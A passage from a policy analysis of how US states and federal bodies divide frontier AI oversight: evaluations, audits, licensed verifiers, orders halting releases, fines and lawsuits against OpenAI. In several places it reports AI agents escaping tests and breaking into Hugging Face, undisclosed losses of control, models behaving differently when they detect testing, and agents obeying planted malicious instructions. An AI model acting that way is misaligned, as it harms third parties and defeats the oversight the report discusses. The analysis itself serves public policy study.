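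Defenders of the law reply that officials don't yet know enough to write a good standard. Ziosi writes that regulating early may lock in ineffective policies while regulating late may leave people unprotected, and presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that it may be a strength that the law doesn't prescribe specific practices, because technologists know more than legislators about good practice.

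This reply works against a detailed technical standard, but not against a standard format. California could let each company choose its own thresholds and still require it to list them in a table, with each model's results beside them and a reason for any blank. The Legislature seems to have wanted something similar, since it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the duties it then wrote don't specify a format. Without one, the evidence that Ziosi hopes for will be hard to compare, unlike the pounds of solvent that factories report under the chemical right-to-know law.

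Legislators would not have to write the technical content themselves. Gallagher points to American accounting, where a private nonprofit board writes the standards under SEC oversight. A similar board for frontier AI could revise its template every few months. Companies might still challenge a mandatory format on free-speech grounds.

### Where the five tests point

The main argument for a single national format is the cost of complying with different state rules. The format would be a minimum, so states could still ask extra questions. Until it exists, New York's financial regulator could use its rulemaking power to try a template. Developers would probably publish their completed templates for everyone, so Congress could see whether the answers were useful.

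Scale and spillovers favour having a national body check whether developers' answers are true. California's government is gaining some expertise, and one member of the writing group behind Ziosi's report now works at the state's emergency services office, but a few hires cannot test a model. The internal-use summaries should go to the national body as well as to California, a change that would add one line to the statute.

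States can keep the power to punish developers for lies and broken promises, as they do for securities fraud, because the evidence is often public. From January 2027, if California's Attorney General does nothing about a risk assessment missing from a developer's website, New York's could act on the same evidence.

More enforcers would also give companies more reason to promise less, so minimum content requirements have to come first. Otherwise, enforcement by three attorneys general would mostly encourage companies to keep their frameworks vague.

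## Testing models, auditing developers and stopping a release

Developers do their own testing before they publish a risk tier for a new model, and none of the three state laws requires anyone else to repeat it. Politicians who call for an "evaluation mandate" could mean any of four remedies. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a biosecurity test before every release and to add safeguards if the result is bad. In a capability evaluation, government scientists would run their own test of whether the model helps a novice make a pathogen. In an adequacy review, an independent verification organisation would judge whether the company's test and safeguards are good enough. In a compliance audit, an auditor would confirm that the company ran the test before the release date. The fourth remedy is a government order to keep the model off the market.

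| | What goes in | Who does it | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | The model, and a set of dangerous tasks | Government scientists, at present CAISI | A measurement of what the model can do | Access is voluntary, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test |
| Adequacy review | The framework, test results and internal records | A licensed private verifier | A judgement on whether the safeguards are good enough | Nobody has agreed what "enough" means |
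| Compliance audit | The company's published promises and its records | An auditor the company hires | A report on which promises the company kept | An auditor cannot check a vague promise |
| Power to halt a model | Evidence of danger from any source | A government | An order suspending release or use | The evidence may arrive late, and officials may misuse the power |

### Why Illinois can audit what it cannot test

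Legislators wrote audit duties into SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but none of those duties lasted. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the deletion of New York's audit duty to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Illinois kept its audit duty although the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports.

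Illinois officials do not need a laboratory for any of this. The company pays an auditor to check its conduct against its own framework, using its logs and information from its staff. In the biosecurity example, the auditor compares the test date with the release date and asks for evidence that the promised safeguards were running. This takes access and patience, but the auditor does not have to know whether the test was a good one. The state has to read the report and sue if it finds a breach there.

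An audit like this could have settled much of the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, because an auditor with OpenAI's records could have quickly checked whether the company had assessed the model for loss of control.

The trade groups objected that there were no certified auditors, no auditing methods and no accepted safety standards. The NYU center replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to develop them, and that the duty will create demand for the expertise. The history of financial auditing gives some support to both sides, because it shows that a legal duty can create a profession but that the early reports may be unreliable. Congress required listed companies to publish audited accounts in 1934, but the accounting profession began issuing official statements on auditing procedure only in 1939, after the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented millions of dollars of inventory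 that its auditors never inspected.

Vague frameworks are the bigger problem, because a company that promises only that it "may" consult outsiders complies whether or not it consults anyone. The NYU center suggests that the Illinois emergency agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, and that other states set minimum standards for the frameworks. Minimum standards would do more, because audit guidance cannot make a company's commitments more specific.

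### What CAISI does with a model

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. CAISI was to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

In December 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published an early example of such an evaluation, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The American team gave the model 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45 percent of them, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved, while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 35 percent. Deciding whether OpenAI should have released the model also requires a judgment about how much hacking ability is too much.

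CAISI needs a company's cooperation only when the company keeps its weights private. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. The evaluation found that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. With an unreleased American model, CAISI sees only what the developer agrees to show it.

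CAISI's legal position is weak. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI in its present form and that no statute establishes it. Its funding and staffing are also concerns. The House discussion draft of June 2026 would have written CAISI into law, given it $100 million a year and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The sponsors presumably thought ordinary civil service salaries would not attract experts whom AI companies also want to hire.

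### Reviews by invitation

President Trump backed away from signing an order on frontier models in May 2026, then signed a revised one on 2 June. The order gives developers the option to submit new technology for review by federal cybersecurity agencies, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The agencies carrying it out include the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, and the cybersecurity agency CISA, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*. The reviewers' expertise is in hacking, so they might not be qualified to notice that a model gives dangerous help with biology.

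Under the order, a participating company gives access to a model first to the government, then to a group of trusted partners that can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, and later to everyone else. The government gets access at most 30 days before the partners. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The period could shrink again, since no company has to take part.

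Practice seems to have become stricter than the text. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a Senate bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Companies have seen the government use export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, so they have good reason not to treat an invitation as optional. But this kind of approval has no published criteria, no deadline and no appeal, which is bad for companies whose models should be approved and for the public, which may need a release to be stopped.

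The accord of 29 September added auditors. Its six signatories are SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They dealt with the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The original text set no dates. In early December, Stan reports, the companies agreed to the following:

- by 31 December 2026, to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls;
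- by 31 January 2027, to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

These auditors will start a year before those in Illinois, so they may be the first to find out whether anyone can audit a frontier developer well. However, the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Microsoft and Amazon, which both publish frontier safety policies, are not among the six. The Illinois law is mandatory for every company that meets its size test.

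### Paying someone to judge the safeguards

An adequacy review judges whether a company's plan is good enough, which an Illinois auditor must not do. California's SB 813 provides for such reviewers, but SB 53 does not require any developer to hire one. The FRONTIER Act would impose that requirement. The details here come from the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service.

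The July text has three tiers. Every frontier developer must publish basic reports. A large developer also needs a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also keep a licensed verifier permanently engaged. The verifier gets unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and it reviews models the company uses only internally, such as the experimental ones behind the Hugging Face break-in.

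The verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to the company and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company cannot soften it before the government reads it. The company then has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any faults, and the verifier has another seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate. If something changes between reports, such as a model showing a new ability, the verifier must send a supplement within seven days of concluding that its earlier opinion no longer holds.

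All of this depends on the standard the verifier applies. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $200 billion of benefits and the disaster would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is below 2 percent ($200 billion divided by $10 trillion). No existing test can distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance. The formula also lets a more useful model pose a greater risk, and the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit.

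The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law rely on methods that do not yet exist, so those methods must be developed before the duties can be carried out. The House bill partly addresses this problem by requiring each applicant for a licence to submit its own methods and benchmarks for approval. Several verifiers could then try different approaches under one regulator, which would give some of the benefit of state experiments without fifty versions of the rule.

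The developer chooses and pays its verifier, which recalls the charter shopping that worried critics of bank regulation. The bill has conflict-of-interest rules, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. A verifier also loses its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had warned the company and proposed a remedy. But disasters are rare, which weakens this last threat, because a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before one exposed it.

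### Three bills for stopping a model

Two newer proposals appeared alongside the revised FRONTIER Act in the autumn. Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote the MONITOR Act, having argued in September for putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. The three had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The table follows Hashim and colleagues' comparison. All three proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

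| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or reviews | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required for each release | Yes, set by the government |
| What happens if the regulator does nothing | The company may release the model | The company may not release it | The model must still meet the standards |

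The bills differ most in the bottom row. Under the FRONTIER Act, which gives the agency the power to block a release, an understaffed agency would let everything through. Under the MONITOR Act, which requires approval, the same agency would hold everything up or, more likely, start approving models with little scrutiny, because companies waiting to sell a product complain loudly. Requiring approval is therefore safer than a power to block only if the agency has competent reviewers.

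The July FRONTIER text spells out how a block would work:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk at a very large developer must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts at most 45 days.
3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
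4. A final order requires a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time on a fresh finding.

A model could therefore be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify the order again. The order can also cover internal use, fine-tuned copies and later models trained largely on the blocked one. It could do little about a model whose weights the developer had already published.

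The Secretary would also lose some freedom. The text makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to stop a release informally, or to use a law meant for something else, would have to find a different justification. That protects companies from the kind of unwritten approval that has developed in 2026, but it may leave no remedy for a danger that is serious and not yet "imminent". In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) similarly argues that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

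The SAFE draft goes furthest, since government staff would test models before a company used them internally or released them, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight requirement would let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, the evaluators would start work in December 2028. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

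Until then, the Secretary would be deciding whether to halt models without the evaluators meant to supply the evidence. It would make more sense to send CAISI staff into the companies first, under existing agreements, and introduce the binding standards afterward. But inspectors who share an office with engineers for years may come to see things the engineers' way, as bank examiners sometimes do with local banks.

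In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would override state laws, and that negotiators wanted it to include a similar power to block models and a duty of care for AI companies.

### The case for one national evaluator

Part of the case for national testing is that it avoids duplicate work. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who proposed the July bill with Obernolte, described it as focusing on a "handful" of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If the six companies in the White House accord each released five models a year, a national team would have 30 to test. Fifty state teams would run 1,500 tests on the same 30 models, and there are not enough specialists to staff those teams.

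To tell whether a model gives real help with building a nuclear weapon, evaluators also need to know which steps are hard, and governments classify that knowledge. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes how the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, assessed the company's models and helped it build a filter to separate dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones. No state has an equivalent agency. CAISI's mandate is for unclassified work, so even the federal government needs several agencies to do both classified and unclassified testing.

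A release decision is also hard to confine to one state. If New York banned a model that could help someone design a pathogen, the developer could block New York users and sell it in New Jersey, and New Yorkers would be no safer. The ban would protect them only if it stopped the release everywhere, and then New York's legislature would be deciding for the whole country.

#### The cryptography findings

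A December 2026 case shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic had used their models for research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret, and told the government about weaknesses they found. The NSA asked both companies to pause the research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). Hashim and colleagues note that the agency also urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards.

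The companies answered on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

A state regulator would have been little use here. To judge the danger, a regulator must know which military and banking systems rely on the affected methods and how fast their owners can replace them, and sharing those details with more offices increases the risk of espionage. The state laws also fit poorly because their definition of catastrophic risk excludes expert help to a human hacker, whereas the July FRONTIER text covers help with a "cyber weapon".

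Yet the federal government could only ask. The July text might not have allowed an emergency order either, since it requires an imminent risk and the companies denied there was one. The NSA also reads other countries' messages, so it may benefit from keeping a flaw secret even when a hospital would benefit from a quick repair. If only the NSA knows about the flaw, nobody outside the intelligence services can argue for repairing it. An agency without a code-breaking mission should therefore help decide when to disclose flaws, which is a reason to give CAISI's parent department that role.

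Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Her argument is a reason not to rely on any one country's controls for very long. A pause by a San Francisco lab gives people time to replace the old cryptographic methods only until someone elsewhere finds the same flaw.

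### Whether voluntary testing lasts

Opponents of relying on the federal government point out that a new president can cancel whatever the last one arranged. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the states later adopted, to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and did not sign his own order on model reviews until June 2026.

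The testing did better than the order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements in August 2024, under Biden. The program continued under the next president with a new name, and by mid-2026 it covered five companies. So testing seems less likely to stop than critics suggest, at least while both parties are worried about AI.

A less visible failure is more likely, in which a company agrees to tests in general but offers less access or time for the one model that worries its own staff. CAISI would have no power to insist, and outsiders would probably not know. The government may also be lenient with a model that its own military relies on. A statute giving CAISI a right of access would address companies' reluctance to allow tests, but not the government's reluctance to be strict.

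### How the European Union divides the work

The European Union also had to divide enforcement between a central regulator and its member states, of which there are 27. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The office can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026, and it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

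National authorities supervise most products built on those models, such as software that ranks job applicants. If a French regulator investigating such a product cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must send whatever the Office considers relevant within 30 days. American states have no such right to information from CAISI, and it would take little to give them one.

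The European arrangement provides a weaker backup. If the AI Office ignores a dangerous model, a national authority can ask the Commission to act but cannot act against the developer itself. The AI Office also lacks secret information about weapons and hackers that national intelligence agencies hold, because the AI Act leaves national security to the member states. The US federal government has both the evaluators and the secret information, so central testing makes more sense there than in the EU.

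### What the states could still do

Spillovers and scale both favor having a national body run capability evaluations and issue orders that halt a release. Compliance audits are different because a private auditor does the skilled work and one audit can serve every state. Preparing for the Illinois audit was by far the largest extra cost in the earlier estimate of state paperwork, but California and New York could accept the same report at almost no extra cost.

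Adequacy reviews fall between the two. If states licensed verifiers, the verifiers might be as lenient as state bank examiners, and a developer would have to satisfy every state's standard of acceptable risk at once. A single national licence for verifiers is better, provided that state attorneys general can read the reports, as the July text allowed.

States could still guard against a lapse in federal testing. Illinois could add a clause to its audit requirement so that if CAISI has not tested a model before release, the developer must hire an outside evaluator and send the results to the state. Developers could avoid that expense by giving CAISI proper access, so the clause would support the federal program while it worked and replace part of it if it stopped. The chemicals law similarly lets states act again when the EPA misses a deadline.

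Private evaluators such as METR would only partly replace federal testing. They can test how well a model hacks or works on its own, but they lack the classified knowledge needed for the nuclear and biological tests. Some states may not wait for federal testing to fail. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California lawmakers want independent safety auditors stationed inside AI companies.

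## Penalties and lawsuits

When a developer skips an audit, misleads the public or hides an incident, the usual punishment is a fine that government lawyers win in court. Under each of the three state laws, only that state's Attorney General can sue for that fine. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

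The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who opted in could have sued to collect them. Breaching an emergency order to suspend a model would have cost up to $10 million a day, or $450 million over the 45 days a provisional order could last. Wilful breaches would have been a crime.

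### A report that arrives a month late

Suppose a large developer's agent escapes from a test and injures someone, which is a critical safety incident under every regime. The company discovers this at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, when all three state laws will be in force, and reports it at 9 a.m. on 31 March. The penalties in the table apply if nobody is in further danger (further danger would trigger the 24-hour rules), a court treats one late report as one violation, and the court imposes the maximum penalty.

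| | Who can sue | Report due | Days late | Maximum, first breach | Maximum, repeat breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | State Attorney General | 16 March | 15 | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York | State Attorney General | 4 March | 27 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois | State Attorney General | 4 March | 27 | $1 million | $3 million |
| All three states | | | | $3 million | $7 million |
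| FRONTIER Act, July text | US Attorney General and opted-in state attorneys general | 4 March | 27 | $27 million | $27 million |

The federal figure would replace the state figures, because the July text displaced the state reporting duties.

None of these sums would hurt the biggest companies much. $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue for a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold in the state laws. For a developer with $50 billion, $1 million is about ten minutes of revenue and $27 million is less than five hours.

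The daily fine still gives companies a better incentive to report. Under the state laws, a company that has missed the deadline risks no larger fine by staying silent for another month. Under the July text, each extra day could add $1 million, so hiding an incident for a year past the deadline could cost $365 million.

But a daily fine is harsh on a company that makes an honest mistake about whether an incident counts. Such mistakes are easy to make when analysts disagree, as they did about the Hugging Face break-in. Congress could let an unsure developer keep fines from accruing by sending a one-paragraph notice.

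### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July break-in. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he had served a subpoena on the company on 30 September, less than seven weeks earlier. Both claims rest on general state law:

- The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
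- A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. The California Department of Justice, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

Bonta might also have sued under SB 53, which bars misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. General law is probably easier to use, because the state only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, without connecting them to a possible disaster with more than 50 casualties. A claim over the missing incident report would also have contradicted the state emergency office's decision that the break-in was not reportable. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because a breach of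 it could count as an "unlawful" practice.

The most damaging evidence came from OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Many of the 80 may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot tell without the details. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding these details. The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get them, since each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other under a judge's supervision.

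California wants court orders ending the alleged practices, repayment of money improperly obtained, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law from each defendant. The total fine depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted one for each of a million misled Californians, they would owe $5 billion. The court orders could matter more than the money, because they would probably make OpenAI change how it tests models everywhere.

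OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs have indeed had similar failures. That may help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, where a court could ask whether it took reasonable care, but not against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people.

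The nuisance claim is also the less predictable of the two. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers.

### Too few enforcers or too many

States without a frontier law have also acted against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the claims include deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

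On 14 October eight more states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compare them in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Most of the claims concern harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, but Iowa added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

Private groups are suing too. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups want to halt further AI development, LAist reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under that law have had to show that they lost money or property, so the groups may find it harder than a state would to get their case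 heard.

Having several enforcers is useful mainly because one of them may decline to act, as the federal government might if it relied on a developer's models. State attorneys general already have investigators, subpoena powers and consumer laws. They also answer to different voters. Florida's Attorney General is a Republican and California's is a Democrat, so the same political pressure is unlikely to stop both of them.

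Critics worry first that a developer could be punished repeatedly for the same violation. If all fifty states copied the Illinois law, one false sentence on a developer's website could cost $50 million in first-violation fines. A larger total might be welcome because each fine is so small, but that total would depend on how many states had copied the law rather than how dangerous the false statement was.

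Separate lawsuits can also produce conflicting results. According to Bernard and Hendrix, nine state courts are set to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI. The company could win in Arkansas and lose in Arizona, or agree in one settlement to have people monitor its tests and in another to automate the monitoring. It can run its tests only one way at a time, so the strictest order would probably apply to every test.

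The third worry is politics. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and suing a famous company attracts attention. Miller (2025) reports that Bonta told a legal conference he wanted California to lead on regulating AI in the absence of federal action. Asking a judge to change how a lab runs its tests is a way to regulate without a legislature. The advocacy groups' lawsuit goes further, because it would let a single San Francisco judge decide whether the whole country gets new models.

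These objections apply most to lawsuits under broad laws such as public nuisance, where the judge decides what the company should have done, and less to lawsuits over a written duty with a deadline.

### Enforcing a national rule without writing it

The opt-in provision in the July FRONTIER text would have given states that more limited role. Ohio, for example, has no frontier law. Its Attorney General could have opted in to receive incident reports and sued for up to $27 million over the report in the example, which was 27 days late. But Ohio could not have shortened the 72-hour deadline, widened the definition of an incident or raised the fine. Congress would have set those terms, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have filled in the details by regulation. Developers would have had one set of rules to follow, and up to 51 governments could have enforced it.

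States would still have some influence over how courts interpreted the rule. If the Under Secretary thought an agent escaping its sandbox was not a "loss of control", a state attorney general could sue anyway and ask a judge to decide. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the state's reading would have a fair chance.

In the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, Congress let state attorneys general sue companies that break federal rules on children's data. The attorneys general must normally notify the Federal Trade Commission first, and the Commission can join the case. While the Commission has its own case against a company, states cannot start another over the same violation.

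Barring states from suing once a federal agency has sued prevents double punishment, but an agency friendly to a developer could file a weak case and block the states from suing. A frontier AI law could let states join the federal case and object to a lenient settlement, and it could cap the total fine for each breach, however many governments sue.

Opting in would not have replaced lawsuits like Bonta's. The July text preserved generally applicable state laws, so *California v. OpenAI* could probably have gone ahead. OpenAI might have objected to a court order requiring it to publish more about its incidents, arguing that it amounted to a new state disclosure duty.

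### Paying the victims

Government fines do not compensate the company that was attacked. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI under tort law, the mostly state-made rules on when people must pay for harm they cause. To win a negligence claim, it would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed in that duty and so caused the loss. This is hard to prove because OpenAI holds most of the records. Claims that require intent, such as computer trespass, may be harder, because OpenAI does not indicate that anyone told the agents to attack.

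The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. If that liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, Hugging Face would only need to show that OpenAI's models caused its losses. OpenAI has already admitted that its models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

Tort law handles spillovers between states better than state regulation does, because a New York company that wins its case can recover its losses from a Californian one. But one model serves every state, so the state with the strictest liability rule could decide how careful developers must be everywhere. A federal liability rule would avoid this only if it also displaced stricter state rules.

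Liability is a weaker deterrent against the worst disasters because victims cannot collect more than a company has. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of harm, victims would recover at most 5 percent. The complaint from Platkin LLP cites a warning in Anthropic's share registration documents that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

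Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, requires operators of large reactors to buy private insurance and share the cost of a major accident through an industry pool, and in return limits what they owe. Victims' claims still mostly follow the tort law of the state where the accident happened. A similar pool for frontier developers would let states decide who deserves compensation and give victims a better chance of being paid. Any limit on liability should be high, since developers would have less reason to prevent harm that exceeds it.

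## Constitutional limits and federal executive action against state AI laws

A developer that faces a fine under a state frontier law can ask a federal court to strike the law down. Congress has not preempted any of the three statutes, so the developer would have to rely on the Constitution or existing federal law. The Justice Department can make the same arguments, and President Trump ordered it to do so in December 2025. Nobody appears to have sued to block any of the three laws by early December 2026, so the best evidence of how courts would rule comes from cases about pork, greenhouse gases and other AI laws.

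### Burdens on trade between states

The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade among the states. Courts have inferred that this also limits what states can do, even where Congress has not acted. This limit, called the dormant commerce clause, mainly stops states from favouring their own businesses. If California exempted San Francisco companies from SB 53, a developer in Seattle would very probably win a lawsuit over the exemption.

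None of the three states did anything like that, so a challenger would have to rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). In that case, Arizona had ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack his fruit inside the state. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower, holding that even a law treating in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

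*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that argument harder to win. It concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, which mostly affects farmers elsewhere because the state raises few pigs. The producers conceded that the ban treated Californian and outside farmers alike, but argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states. No justice accepted such a rule. On *Pike*, three justices thought judges had no way to weigh animal welfare against the cost of pork, while six would keep some version of the test. The producers lost by five votes to four.

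The pork producers' complaint resembles the usual complaint about state frontier laws, that California ends up writing the rules for everyone. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, expects the frontier laws to survive this objection. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that laws such as New York's RAISE Act are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgement on which New York's legislators disagreed. He adds that the justices in *Pike* carefully distinguished the cantaloupe rule from safety laws.

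The costs also look small. If the 125 working days a year assumed earlier for the Illinois audit cost $150,000 and the auditor charged $1 million, the total would be about 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. A judge would struggle to call that clearly excessive relative to even a small reduction in the risk of mass casualties.

Evaluation mandates are the state AI rules most vulnerable to the dormant commerce clause, if a state uses them to change or stop a model. In *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law limiting trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars, partly because railroads had to break up longer trains and reassemble them after crossing the state. The majority in *Ross* distinguished such cases rather than overruling them. A state rule that forced retraining would look more like the train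 limit than the pork ban because, as Frazier points out, new pens cost far less than a second training run. No state now has such a rule.

### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), governments have found it fairly easy to defend rules that require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. They need a much stronger justification to make a company publish opinions.

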